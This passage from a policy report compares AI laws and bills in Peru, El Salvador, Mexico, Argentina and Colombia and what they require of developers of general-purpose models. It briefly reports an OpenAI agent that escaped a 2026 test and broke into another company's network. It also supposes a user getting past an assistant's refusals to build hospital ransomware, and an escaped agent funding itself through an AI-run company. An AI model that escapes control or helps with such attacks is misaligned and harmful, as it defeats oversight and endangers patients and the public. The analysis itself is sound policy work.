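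### Duties, dates and the supervisor in Peru

Companies with a high-risk system must tell users what it is for and what kinds of decisions it can make, and explain results that affect human rights. They must keep a record of how it works, its data sources and its expected social effects. In health, education, justice, finance and access to basic services, trained staff must be able to stop or override the system.

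Public bodies must assess the impact of a high-risk system before using it, but the assessment is voluntary for companies. A company that does one and finds a risk to human rights must reduce that risk and keep the documents for at least three years. Companies that don't look for risks avoid this duty, so careful companies take on more work. The secretariat is supposed to promote awards for companies that carry out the assessment, which may offset this a little.

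Whatever a system's risk level, companies must have written policies on safety, privacy and accountability and must train their staff in the risks of AI. The regulation also includes a principle that systems should be safe throughout their life and minimise the risks of misuse. A regulator could read this as a reason for developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the text does not specify what a developer must do to comply.

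Most of these duties fall on "the developer or deployer", without specifying which. A bank in Lima that checks loan applications with an American model must have a record of the model's data sources, which it has never seen, but the bank and the developer can each say the other is responsible for the record. Brazil's bill would require the developer to cooperate if it supplies the model through an API, but Peru's regulation has no such rule.

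The duties on companies take effect in stages, depending on the sector in which someone uses the AI:

| Sector of use | Deadline for companies |
|---|---|
| Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | September 2026 |
| Transport, commerce and labour | September 2027 |
| Production, agriculture, energy and mining | September 2028 |
| All other uses | September 2029 |

Small companies have two years and microbusinesses three. The prohibitions have applied since January 2026, separately from this timetable. A general-purpose assistant probably belongs in the last row of the timetable, so its developer may have until September 2029 to write a safety policy, by which time models will probably be far more capable than today's.

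The secretariat can ask for information, issue technical alerts and monitor prohibited and high-risk systems. It cannot impose fines, and the regulation gives it no extra money. When it suspects a breach, it must tell the authority responsible, such as the data protection authority or, for public officials, the comptroller general. People who think an AI system has harmed them can also complain to Indecopi, the consumer and competition agency, or to the cybercrime police.

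*IA y regulación en Perú* (Aynosa, 2026) treats AI as a regulatory risk for Peruvian companies and discusses fines, but any fine has to come from a law enforced by another authority. Misusing personal data breaks the data protection law as well as the AI rules. Failing to keep the record for a high-risk system may break only the AI rules, in which case nobody can punish it. A bill in the records of the Congreso de la República would apply each sector's existing penalties to every breach of the AI rules. That would help to penalize breaches by banks and clinics, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not belong to any regulated sector.

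### El Salvador's law and its agency

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly passed its AI law in February 2025, on the president's initiative, and amended it in July. The *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025) defines generative models as AI models designed to create new content such as text, images and audio. The Corte Suprema de Justicia (2026) cited the law's definition of AI, which covers "systems or models", in a constitutional case that also considered generative AI in public administration and the courts.

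El Salvador's law creates the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA), whose director the president appoints for five years. ANIA has to promote AI and supervise compliance with the law. It can charge for its services and accept private donations. None of its five divisions is specifically responsible for enforcement. When ANIA finds a breach, it reports the company to the institution that regulates that company, if there is one.

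ANIA must also write a framework for assessing AI risks, but the framework's requirements are compulsory only for systems that handle confidential, restricted or personal data. They would often apply to a chatbot, because users tell it about themselves. A model that designs toxins from published research might not be covered, since the requirements depend on the data a system handles and not on what the system can do.

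The law's main incentives are legal protections, which it calls safeguards, for anyone who joins a national register and complies with the technical rules that apply to them:

- Courts and authorities should avoid orders that restrict the use of publicly accessible data to train AI, as long as that use respects copyright and privacy.
- Research and experiments create no liability, even for unintended consequences, unless they involve a commercial release or directly interfere with users' rights.
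- Developers and operators are not liable for other people's misuse of their tools if they show reasonable efforts to meet the established standards of safety, ethics and operation.
- Companies that export AI legally are not responsible for how people use it abroad.

The third safeguard is the most important for general-purpose models. It is not very radical, because many courts would be reluctant to make a careful manufacturer pay for a customer's crime. But it is difficult to decide what counts as careful. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), a resolution implementing the law, defines reasonable efforts as proportionate, "commercially viable" measures that a prudent company in the industry would take. If most of the industry skips a test, a developer can argue that prudent companies do not run it.

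The law also forbids any restriction on using, changing or developing open-source models and their weights, as long as the use complies with Salvadoran law and international agreements. A later statute could still restrict a dangerous model, but ANIA probably could not restrict one on its own. Another clause bars private companies from unduly restricting the reuse of what AI generates. That clause could have threatened licences that forbid using a model to build weapons, but ANIA's resolution reduces this risk by treating reasonable limits on use as valid.

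### How ANIA treats general-purpose models

ANIA's resolution mentions general-purpose models but does not define them. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who develops a "modelo de IA de propósito general" (general-purpose AI model) and puts it on the market, whether it is paid or free. Under Article 12, companies that offer models, APIs or cloud services to others do not have to register unless they have some other reason to.

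El Salvador requires operators, the parties that use an AI system, to register when AI is the main factor in a decision about health care, credit, insurance, jobs, education or public services, or when the system performs live biometric identification in public. An insurer in San Salvador that uses a model to decide whom to cover must register, assess the system's impact on applicants and test it for bias. It must also notify people when the AI makes a decision against them without meaningful human review. El Salvador is stricter here than Peru, where a private insurer's impact assessment would be voluntary.

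Developers must make reasonable efforts to design their systems responsibly, document known limitations and safety measures, and tell operators how to use them safely. A later article makes these measures "completely optional" for anyone who deploys a system that generates content for the public. A company that runs its own public chatbot is both developer and deployer, so it could argue that it doesn't have to take any of them.

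ANIA may not demand source code, model weights, architecture, raw training data or internal research processes, nor may it order an outside audit of them. It can ask registered companies for general descriptions, performance figures and statements of compliance. The results of a test for biological-weapons knowledge could count as performance figures, but a developer might call them internal research. Brazil's bill would at least require developers of systemic-risk systems to document their tests.

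The resolution emphasizes help over punishment. ANIA first gives a company that breaks the rules guidance and at least 60 days to correct the problem, then a formal notice, then an order. It refers the case to another authority only if the breaches are serious and repeated. ANIA can skip these steps when a clear and imminent risk requires immediate action to prevent grave harm. This emergency power is the resolution's most useful provision for severe misuse, but the resolution doesn't specify which measures ANIA may take.

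### A hospital attack in Lima and San Salvador

Suppose Boreal offers its general assistant to the public in both countries from its office in Toronto. The assistant usually refuses to help with cyberattacks, but a persistent user can get around the refusals. One user in Lima and another in San Salvador each use it to write software that locks a local hospital's computers, then demand a ransom. The attacks delay several operations, and a patient dies.

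Before the attack in Lima, Boreal has very few legal duties. If the regulation applies to Boreal at all, it classifies the assistant as acceptable risk, and only general principles clearly bind Boreal before 2029. The user has no duties under the regulation because it exempts personal use. The hospital is neither the developer nor the deployer of the assistant.

After the attack, the Peruvian user faces prosecution, and misuse of AI can increase the sentence, according to Osterling's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025). Boreal does not have to report the incident, but the secretariat can ask it for information and coordinate with emergency response teams. If the secretariat considers the attack a grave threat to national cybersecurity, it must immediately inform the intelligence committee of Congress. The hospital can try to sue Boreal under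 ordinary civil law, but it would have to show what Boreal did wrong, and Peru has no standard for testing models.

ANIA's resolution in El Salvador probably does not apply to Boreal. It covers companies that have an establishment or run their systems in the country. It also covers companies that deliberately offer services there, if their AI makes certain decisions about residents. Making an assistant available online worldwide is not enough to bring a company under the resolution. Boreal can still register voluntarily to obtain the safeguards, which requires a representative to receive notices but not a local subsidiary.

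If Boreal has registered and can show reasonable efforts, it is not liable to the hospital. If it is certified under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, it is presumed to have complied, and the hospital would have to rebut that presumption. If Boreal never registered, it lacks this protection, and the hospital can rely on ordinary law. Either way, the attacker remains responsible but probably cannot pay. The hospital and the patient's family are likely to bear most of the loss.

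Registration does have one advantage for victims. To benefit from the safeguard, Boreal must prove that it made reasonable efforts, so it has a reason to test the assistant and keep the results. The limits on what information ANIA can request do not bind the courts, and a judge might want to see evidence that ANIA could not have demanded.

### What implementation has produced

In Peru, the first deadline for companies passed on 10 September 2026. *Tablero digital 2026* (Montezuma, 2026) describes it as the first compulsory deadline and lists the five sectors it covers, while *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA* (Ramirez Huancayo, 2026) reports what it meant for bank loans. The government has also approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030, according to the OECD's *Ley N. 31814, Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial*. The secretariat had 180 working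 days, until around mid-2026, to issue ethical guidelines, but it is unclear whether it met that deadline. Sanctions will be hard to count because other authorities impose them under other laws. Montezuma adds that the government has asked Congress for powers to legislate on cybersecurity and digital governance, which may let it fill some gaps.

El Salvador moved faster at first. ANIA issued its resolution within about six months of the law, and existing systems had a year, until early September 2026, to comply with compulsory registration. Morrison Foerster describes ANIA as the country's lead AI authority, with regulatory and supervisory functions, but the agency does not appear to have published any figures on registrations or sanctions. Its first director resigned on 1 July, after about a year in the post, to work on energy and infrastructure (Periódico Equilibrium, *Renuncia el director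 de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). Ginger Luckey Gaetz joined the agency as an adviser later that month (Alegria, *Ginger Luckey Gaetz se incorpora como asesora de la Agencia IA*, 2026).

El Salvador's clearest recent progress is in promoting AI. In September, the Assembly approved special rules that let the state directly award contracts for national AI projects, including data centres, under certain conditions. ANIA will decide which projects qualify (Alegria, 2026, *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*). This gives the agency a growing role in projects that it may also have to supervise.

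### Investment and unassigned risks

The case for a promotional law is strongest in a small country. El Salvador has about six million people, and a frontier developer could leave its market with little loss. The country has more to gain from telling companies clearly what they may do. The law firm Niubox (2025) presents El Salvador's approach as a way for Latin America to become competitive, and sees Peru's regulation as a first step towards balancing promotion and control. Frontier developers already do safety work for Europe and California, and Salvadorans benefit from it without paying for a regulator.

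There is little evidence that El Salvador's AI law has attracted investment. *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (2026) presents the country's membership of an international AI alliance as a way to encourage investment and innovation. This shows that the government's strategy has brought it partners, but not that the law's liability safeguards have attracted investment. *El Salvador entre los países con menor preparación de la IA* (2026), citing the UN's economic commission for the region, reports that the country is still among the least prepared for AI. The law was little more than a year old then, so this does not show that it has failed.

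The legal texts in both countries leave responsibility for severe risks unassigned. A bank or insurer has more specific duties than the company that trained the model. ANIA's first guiding principle is that obligations apply only where objective data show a material risk that voluntary measures cannot reduce. This is sensible for common harms, such as biased loan decisions, because regulators can collect data and adjust the rules. It works badly for an engineered epidemic, because there might be no convincing data until the epidemic has begun.

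The problem would grow if El Salvador's strategy succeeded. If a company trained and tested frontier models in a Salvadoran data centre, ANIA's resolution would apply because the infrastructure is in the country, but the resolution exempts systems in training from compulsory registration. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's network, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026, the developer could invoke the safeguard for research. The exception for users' rights might not help the victim, because the victim was not a user of the agent.

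El Salvador could assign some of this responsibility without giving up its incentives. What counts as reasonable efforts depends partly on standards that ANIA issues or adopts, so ANIA could specify that, for the most capable models, they include testing whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks and summarizing the results. Peru's secretariat could ask for the same in guidelines, but it has no power to fine developers and would have to rely on their goodwill.

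## What do the proposals in Mexico and Argentina say about advanced models?

Mexico and Argentina have many AI bills but no general AI law. In Mexico, the Senate's main draft would sort AI by risk, but the senators behind it want to amend the constitution first. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government wants as little AI regulation as possible and has proposed letting AI systems run companies. Neither country is close to requiring developers to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

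### Does Mexico's Congress have the power to pass an AI law?

Mexico's constitution leaves to the states every power it does not expressly give to the federal authorities (Article 124), and AI is not among the powers of Congress listed in Article 73. In a text published by the Senado de la República, supporters of adding AI to the list argue that an express power would remove any doubt about such a new subject. They also want a broad, flexible framework that lets regulators respond to new technology immediately through administrative rules.

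These supporters question whether Congress can legislate on AI but do not claim that it is barred from doing so, and Congress has already regulated some uses of AI. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) reports that federal reforms now cover the cloning of artists' voices and images and the algorithms that manage work on digital platforms. Article 73 also lets Congress legislate on commerce, labour, telecommunications and information technology. A federal law on companies that sell access to AI models over the internet could plausibly rest on those powers.

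The amendment matters more because the Senate wants a different type of law, a "general law", which divides responsibility for a subject between the federal government, the states and the municipalities. Congress normally needs a constitutional mandate to write one. *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025) reports that Senator Rolando Zapata, who chairs the Senate's special commission on AI, wants a law that distributes powers in this way. State police forces and city governments use AI under their own authority, which is a good reason to involve them. But a frontier developer in California offers the same model in every Mexican state, so duties on such developers are probably the part of an AI law that Congress could most easily pass without an amendment.

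If Mexico's Congress passed an AI law without clear constitutional authority, a developer facing a large fine could bring an *amparo*, a lawsuit against an act or law that violates constitutional rights, and argue that Congress had no power to pass the law. Brazil's bill has a similar weakness because a senator, not the president, proposed it. Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, accepts that Mexico needs to regulate AI but insists on "pulcritud constitucional" (constitutional tidiness).

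The amendment has made little progress. The commission's working text of July 2025 calls for changes to article 73 and to article 3, which deals with education and science. Congress would then have to amend 17 other laws to match, according to the text's estimate. In the same month, Deputy Iraís Reyes of the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano proposed her own addition to article 73 (gazette of the Cámara de Diputados, 2025). A year later, El Economista still described the constitutional change as a step Congress would have to take before passing the general law.

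An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and the approval of most state legislatures. The coalition led by Morena, President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, has won those majorities for several other amendments since 2024. It could probably do so again if its leaders made AI a priority.

### Four bills and a Senate draft

Between April 2025 and February 2026, Mexican legislators filed at least four bills for a comprehensive AI law:

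- Deputy Gabriela Georgina Jiménez Godoy's federal law for the ethical, sovereign and inclusive development of AI, in Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II-1-2* (2025);
- Deputy Óscar Bautista Villegas's general law for the ethical and technological development of AI, in Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II-3-1* (2025);
- Senator Juanita Guerra Mena's *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), which covers the public and private sectors;
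- Senator Karina Ruiz's *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

The total number of AI bills is higher because legislators have also filed narrower ones, such as a March 2026 proposal on generated content. All four sponsors of the comprehensive bills belong to Morena or its ally, the Green Party, so opposition from other parties does not explain why none has passed. Bautista and Guerra, though both Greens, proposed separate general laws less than three months apart.

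Ruiz's bill would create a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to classify AI systems and write the criteria for assessing their impact. Unlike the commission's plan, it does not start from a constitutional amendment. Frontier developers' duties would depend largely on how the agency classified their products. An agency worried about biological weapons could put the most capable models in a strict class, while one concerned mainly with hiring and credit might not consider them at all. In explaining the bill, Ruiz concentrates on better public services and treats integrity and equal opportunity as essential for avoiding bias, which points towards the second approach.

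Article 43 of Ruiz's bill would allow fines in proportion to the effects of a breach and the profit the offender made from it. Such fines could deter a developer with billions in revenue much more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but only if the law imposes duties on that developer.

The other main proposal, the Senate commission's text, would ban uses such as cognitive manipulation and social scoring, impose stricter controls on high-risk systems and require transparency from limited-risk ones. Everything else would stay under the general rules for each activity. These four levels resemble those in Chile's 2024 bill. El Economista's summary mentions no separate level for general-purpose models.

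Boreal, the hypothetical Canadian developer whose assistant sometimes helps people grow dangerous viruses, would therefore probably have the same light duties as in Chile, unless the high-risk list included general-purpose assistants.

### A ban on dangerous autonomous systems

One proposed ban could affect frontier developers more directly. El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial* describes a Senate proposal, probably a version of the commission's text, written after ten months of consultation. It lists "la operación de sistemas autónomos capaces de causar daño grave a las personas" (operating autonomous systems capable of causing serious harm to people) among the most serious violations. The quote is the newspaper's wording, and the clause itself may be narrower.

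The ban is unusual because it depends on what a system can do. Brazil's and Peru's prohibitions mostly concern systems intended for a bad purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose model can say it had no such intent. That defence would not work against the Mexican clause. If Boreal sold an AI agent that worked by itself on customers' networks, it would need to know whether the agent could break into a hospital and shut down its equipment. The clause as summarised does not require tests, but a company that skipped them could not be confident it was obeying the law.

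Read literally, however, the clause would ban far too much, including driverless lorries and surgical robots, because both can seriously injure people. A regulator would have to limit the ban, perhaps to systems whose operators cannot show that they have the danger under control. Until then, careful companies might keep useful products out of Mexico, while others would assume that nobody meant to enforce the clause.

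The ban also fits loss of control better than catastrophic misuse. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus does not act autonomously, since the user does the work. The ban also applies to operating a system, so if Boreal published its model's weights, a criminal who downloaded them would be the operator, and Boreal might have broken no rule. The same list also includes developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation, but that would not cover a general assistant, which is not designed mainly for crime.

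A new National Authority on Artificial Intelligence would enforce the law. It could issue certifications and impose penalties ranging from a public reprimand to the permanent closure of a platform or service. It would also publish annual reports on emerging risks. These reports may be useful because the authority would have to review what new models can do every year, even if the law gave it no power to make developers provide information.

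The proposal also contains tax incentives, a national AI fund, training for public servants and "neurorights", which protect mental privacy and freedom of thought from AI and devices that interact with the brain. Each of these provisions has supporters, but a short law on the most capable models would not need them, and together they give Congress more to debate and the finance ministry more to fund.

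### Why Mexico has postponed its law

On 21 April 2026 the commission reported that it was ready to present a bill, and on 30 April it announced that it was preparing a legal framework and a national plan. Congress's ordinary session ended that week without a bill reaching the floor. According to the news site Vocero, Zapata described the law as basic and the plan as a separate document for government, business and universities. He had earlier said that the commission would study the constitutional amendment before moving to a general law (Vocero), which is one documented reason why the work has taken so long.

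In July 2026, Mexican President Sheinbaum opened a series of discussions on how social media and AI affect minors, and her government was preparing a proposal on the subject (Uribe, 2026, *Inician foros sobre regulación de redes e IA*). Two months later, she called for a wider debate and opposed banning AI (Uribe, 2026, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*).

By 24 November, Mexico's communication academy had given the Senate 58 proposals on an AI bill (Quadratín Edomex's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA*, 2026). On 30 November, the politician Yeidckol Polevnsky still described AI regulation as part of the Senate's agenda (El Economista's *Regulación de IA está en la agenda del Senado*, 2026).

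On 3 December, President Sheinbaum called AI regulation "indispensable" but announced that forums with specialists and legislators would begin only in 2027 (Gutierrez, 2026, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*). Her remarks covered both AI in general and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Zócalo, 2026, *‘Es indispensable regular la IA’*). She also acknowledged that people disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI (Zócalo, 2026, *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México*). Since she raised that subject, she might well accept a chapter on frontier models, although she has not proposed one.

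Other explanations for the delay are plausible but unproven. Zapata belongs to the PRI, an opposition party, and Morena may not want to pass a major law under his name. Trade talks with the United States may make the government cautious about rules that affect American companies. The federal elections in June 2027 could also draw attention away from the forums. However, supporters of an amendment may try to pass it before September, when a new Chamber of Deputies takes office and the coalition could lose its two-thirds majority there.

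### Mexican arguments for waiting and for acting

Castillo Vázquez (2026) reports in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* that Sheinbaum wants a discussion before Mexico regulates AI, so that the country does not make a mistake. She might have in mind clauses like the ban on dangerous autonomous systems. If badly written, such a clause could block useful products and leave dangerous ones alone, which experts would probably notice in a hearing. Courts might also strike down a law with a weak constitutional basis, and Mexico would then have lost more time than the forums will take.

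The forums will help only if legislators hear from people without a commercial interest in the outcome. Sheinbaum said she had recently asked the visiting head of OpenAI for the company's opinion on regulation. She described OpenAI as a company with open software, but its most capable models are closed, a distinction that matters when drafting rules on frontier models.

In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?* (2026), the columnist José Ramón López-Portillo argues that Mexico needs a law that protects citizens' rights, assigns responsibility and closes legal gaps, while encouraging innovation without technological dependence. His point about responsibility applies especially to severe harm. If an AI agent disabled a Mexican hospital today, a court would have to decide what its developer should have done, with no statute on testing to guide it. Sheinbaum partly agrees, since she also warned that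 Mexico must not fall behind or leave its people vulnerable.

Congress could follow both arguments by handling the two kinds of rules separately. The rules for schools, police forces and employers affect millions of people and deserve long hearings. Requiring a few foreign companies to give Mexico the safety documents they already publish or file elsewhere would need much less preparation, and Congress could easily repeal the requirement if it proved useless.

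### Argentina's competing bills

Members of Argentina's Congress have filed at least ten AI bills separate from the government's own, at least seven of them in 2025 or 2026. By July 2025 there were enough proposals for the library of Congress (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación) to compile a legislative dossier on the subject, *Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The bills fall roughly into those that would regulate AI across the economy and those that deal with one problem or sector.

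The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* (National Law on Sovereign Artificial Intelligence), a bill published by Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, would create a comprehensive framework for developing, adopting, regulating and supervising AI systems. The first aim in Article 1 contains the bill's closest reference to frontier risk: to guarantee respect for fundamental rights, "la seguridad pública y el interés general" (public safety and the general interest). A regulator could cite public safety when demanding tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, but the clause does not itself oblige developers to do anything. The bill also aims to strengthen technological sovereignty by building Argentina's own capabilities, which suggests concern about the dangers of depending on foreign AI.

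Senator Juan Carlos Romero's bill (Romero, 2025) is intended to control the development, implementation and use of AI systems "dentro del territorio argentino" (within Argentine territory). Because it covers development, it is broader than a law that covers only use. But an imported model was developed abroad, so the bill would clearly cover only its implementation and use in Argentina.

*Régimen Jurídico Aplicable para el Uso Responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), another bill before the Chamber, is better suited to a country that imports its models. It covers AI "introducida, distribuida, utilizada, aplicada y comercializada" (introduced, distributed, used, applied and sold) in Argentina, which resembles the EU act's rule for foreign providers. But the "and" could cause the same trouble as it does in Brazil's bill. If all five conditions have to be met, a company that gives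 its model away can argue that the bill doesn't cover it because nothing was sold. A court would more likely treat the conditions as alternatives, but changing "and" to "or" would remove the doubt.

A fourth broad bill, *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* (2025), sets out values, principles and actions for state bodies and supports private organisations in adopting them. At least in its stated objectives, the bill is more guidance than regulation, so a frontier developer could endorse all its principles without changing a model.

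The narrower bills cover:

- civil liability for harm caused by AI, in *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*;
- promotion of AI in industry and public services, with open data for training models, in *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*;
- promotion of AI research and development as a strategic national interest, in *Presupuestos Mínimos para la Promoción del desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026);
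- AI that the national government buys or uses, in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* (2026);
- personal data and access to public information, in *Regulación del uso de sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026);
- compulsory labels on AI-generated content, in a bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2026).

Of these, the liability bill could matter most to frontier model developers. It aims to guarantee compensation for victims and legal certainty for companies. If courts could make Boreal pay when its assistant helped someone attack a hospital, Boreal would have a financial reason to test the assistant before release. But Boreal would argue that the attacker, not the system, caused the damage. The bill would change Boreal's behaviour only if courts could hold a developer responsible for misuse it could have foreseen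 and prevented.

The public-sector bill offers a modest alternative. Argentine agencies, like Chile's ministries, could buy access to a model only if its developer shares its test results. Legislators would need to add this requirement, since the bill's stated concerns are rights, transparency, data protection and human supervision.

### Milei's plan for companies run by AI

By contrast, President Javier Milei proposed a special legal regime for AI in a June 2026 Financial Times column while promising to keep the technology "sin regular" (unregulated), according to La Capital de Mar del Plata's *Milei promueve el desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial en Argentina* (2026). The regime is compatible with that promise because it would give companies new legal options instead of new duties. iProfesional's *Milei llevó al Financial Times su plan para desarrollar la IA* (2026) presents the plan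 as a bid for technology investment. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy had already announced a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion.

The main legislative result in Argentina is a bill the government sent to Congress in late May 2026 to replace the 1972 company law (Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). It would allow automated companies, which AI could run without human managers, and decentralised autonomous organisations, which their members run through rules written in software. It would also reduce the state's role in how companies organise themselves, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026).

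Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill had not become law by late September, when Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, quoted technology analysts who called it a "salto al vacío" (leap into the void).

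Culshaw describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI, while Gestión describes it as giving legal personality to companies that AI manages. The change Gestión describes is less dramatic, because every company already has legal personality and can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and AI would only take over the managers' job. La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) describes the companies as "semi-autonomous", which suggests that people may keep some role.

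Even the modest version is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI systems. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control needs computers to run on and money to pay for them. An agent that legally manages a company might already have a bank account and contracts with cloud providers, and its payments would look like ordinary business. Shutting it down could require a court order against the company as well as a technical fix. The government could reduce this danger by requiring a named person who can stop the system at any time and is held responsible for failing to do so.

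The bill would reform company law, which does not normally impose duties on model developers. If Boreal's model ran a trading firm in Buenos Aires and stole from its customers, the customers would sue the firm. Once the firm's money ran out, they would have to show that Boreal or the firm's owners were at fault under other laws.

Milei wants Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of navigation, a comparison quoted in Brasil de Fato's critical account of the plan, *Como Milei quer transformar a Argentina em um laboratório desregulado de IA* (2026). The analogy suits a reform of company law, because Amsterdam's merchants financed dangerous voyages through a company whose investors risked only the money they had put in. Unlike those investors, a hospital attacked by an escaped AI agent would not have chosen the risk.

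### Why Argentina's other bills stall

Limits on federal power are a smaller obstacle to AI legislation in Argentina than in Mexico. Argentina's Congress writes the civil, commercial and criminal codes for the whole country, so it could impose liability or safety duties on developers without a constitutional amendment.

One documented obstacle is that a bill lapses if neither chamber passes it in the parliamentary year it is filed or the following one. Romero first filed his bill in 2023 and had to submit it again on 5 March 2025, a few days after the old one would have expired. The new bill will lapse at the end of February 2027 unless one chamber passes it first. A proposal that lapses has to restart the committee process, even if legislators have already held hearings on it.

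The government's position is the other clear obstacle. Milei has publicly promised to leave AI unregulated, and he can veto any bill that would regulate it. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto. It is less certain that the number of competing bills has caused the delay. Committees can merge bills, as Chile's Congress did, and Argentina's legislators might have done so if they had expected the result to become law.

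The best argument for the government's approach is that Argentina does not train frontier models, so a strict law would be unlikely to change how American or Chinese companies build them. But such a law could discourage investors who are choosing between Argentina and its neighbours. Milei and Sturzenegger can also argue that an experiment with automated companies would show which problems are real, and Congress could then write rules for those.

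Supporters of legislation can answer that some rules also help companies. The liability bill's stated aims, for example, include legal certainty for operators of AI systems as well as compensation for victims. DataGénero's *Regulacion de la IA en Argentina 2025* (2025), a catalogue of bills going back to April 2023, calls for a deeper debate with more public participation, which Congress can hold without discouraging investment.

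If Milei's plan succeeded, it would also strengthen the case for regulation, because Argentina would have far more influence over a data centre in Patagonia than it has over a model trained in California. If a developer tested frontier agents there and one escaped, Argentina would be the country best placed to stop it. A duty to report such an incident within a day would cost an investor almost nothing compared with the data centre itself, and it would be easiest to agree on before construction began.

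## What do Colombia, Uruguay, Costa Rica and regional bodies propose?

Colombia, Uruguay and Costa Rica have no general AI law, and their main bills and strategies appear to set no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Colombian government's bill would have covered foreign developers, but it lapsed in June 2026 without a vote. Uruguay relies on a national strategy and has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which would commit it to managing the risks of AI systems if it ratified. Ministers from across the region have issued three non-binding declarations on AI.

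### Colombia's government bill

President Gustavo Petro's government filed an AI bill on 7 May 2025, according to the Colombian Senado de la República's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley N° 442*. Its title referred to "ethical and responsible" development. On 28 July, ministers and allied legislators filed another version, Bill 043, whose title added "competitive" and "innovative". Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official gazette, contains the text that two rapporteurs recommended for a first debate that December.

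Bill 043 had a very broad scope. Article 2 covered anyone involved at any stage of an AI system's life, from design and training to import and use, if the system met one of four conditions:

- someone physically developed, trained, deployed or used it in Colombia;
- it had legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people or companies there;
- it used personal data, works or other information from Colombia;
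- it depended on databases, platforms or other essential inputs supplied from Colombia.

Boreal, the imaginary Canadian developer, would have met the second condition as soon as it sold businesses in Bogotá access to its model. It might have met the third even earlier, by training the model on Colombian newspapers. Colombia's bill would have made clear whether such a company has duties, which Peru's regulation does not.

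Article 4 had 25 definitions, including one for deepfakes, but none for general-purpose models, generative AI or systemic risk. It defined a developer as anyone who designs or develops "un sistema o modelo de IA" (an AI system or model) to market it or put it into operation, so a company that sold only a model would have counted as a developer.

The same definition made developers responsible for technical quality, robustness, reducing bias and "transparencia sobre capacidades y limitaciones del sistema" (transparency about the system's capabilities and limitations). This was the bill's most useful wording on advanced models. If Boreal's tests showed that its assistant could help someone grow a dangerous virus, a regulator could have argued that Boreal had to disclose that capability, but the definition did not require Boreal to run such a test.

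### Known risks and "speculative" ones

Article 5 sorted systems into four levels:

- Critical risk. These systems could substantially contradict fundamental rights, human dignity or the overriding public interest. The bill prohibited their general use but allowed exceptions, such as scientific research under independent ethical supervision. Examples included harmful subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public authorities.
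- High risk. These systems would have needed a conformity assessment, risk management, transparency and human supervision before sale. The areas listed included critical infrastructure, education, employment, public benefits and justice.
- Specific transparency duties. Chatbots had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, and deepfakes needed a label.
- Minimal or no risk. Companies could follow voluntary codes of conduct.

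The level depended on the system's "uso previsto específico" (specific intended use), its deployment context, and how severe and likely the harm was. As in Chile, Boreal's general assistant would probably have had only transparency duties, because it talks to people.

A bolder regulator could have classified Boreal's assistant at the critical level. That level's definition covered a system's development as well as its use, the examples were not exhaustive, and the authority could update the classification. But Boreal could have replied that nobody intended its assistant to help start an epidemic, and cited another sentence in article 5, which told regulators to prioritize "riesgos conocidos y demostrables" (known and demonstrable risks) over "puramente especulativos" (purely speculative) ones.

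That sentence is sensible in that a regulator with few staff should probably examine a faulty benefits system before it studies a danger that may never arise. It also sets priorities without forbidding work on less certain risks. But it is a poor rule for harms whose first occurrence could kill thousands of people, because regulators have to act before one happens.

The clause's effect depends largely on what counts as "demonstrable". A laboratory test that shows a model gives workable instructions for growing a virus demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if no one has used it. An OpenAI agent's escape from a test in 2026 also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. Colombia could have read the clause this way and still kept its preference for evidence. But it would then have needed a duty to produce that evidence, and the classification rules contained no such duty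 for general-purpose models.

### Who would have assessed and supervised the systems?

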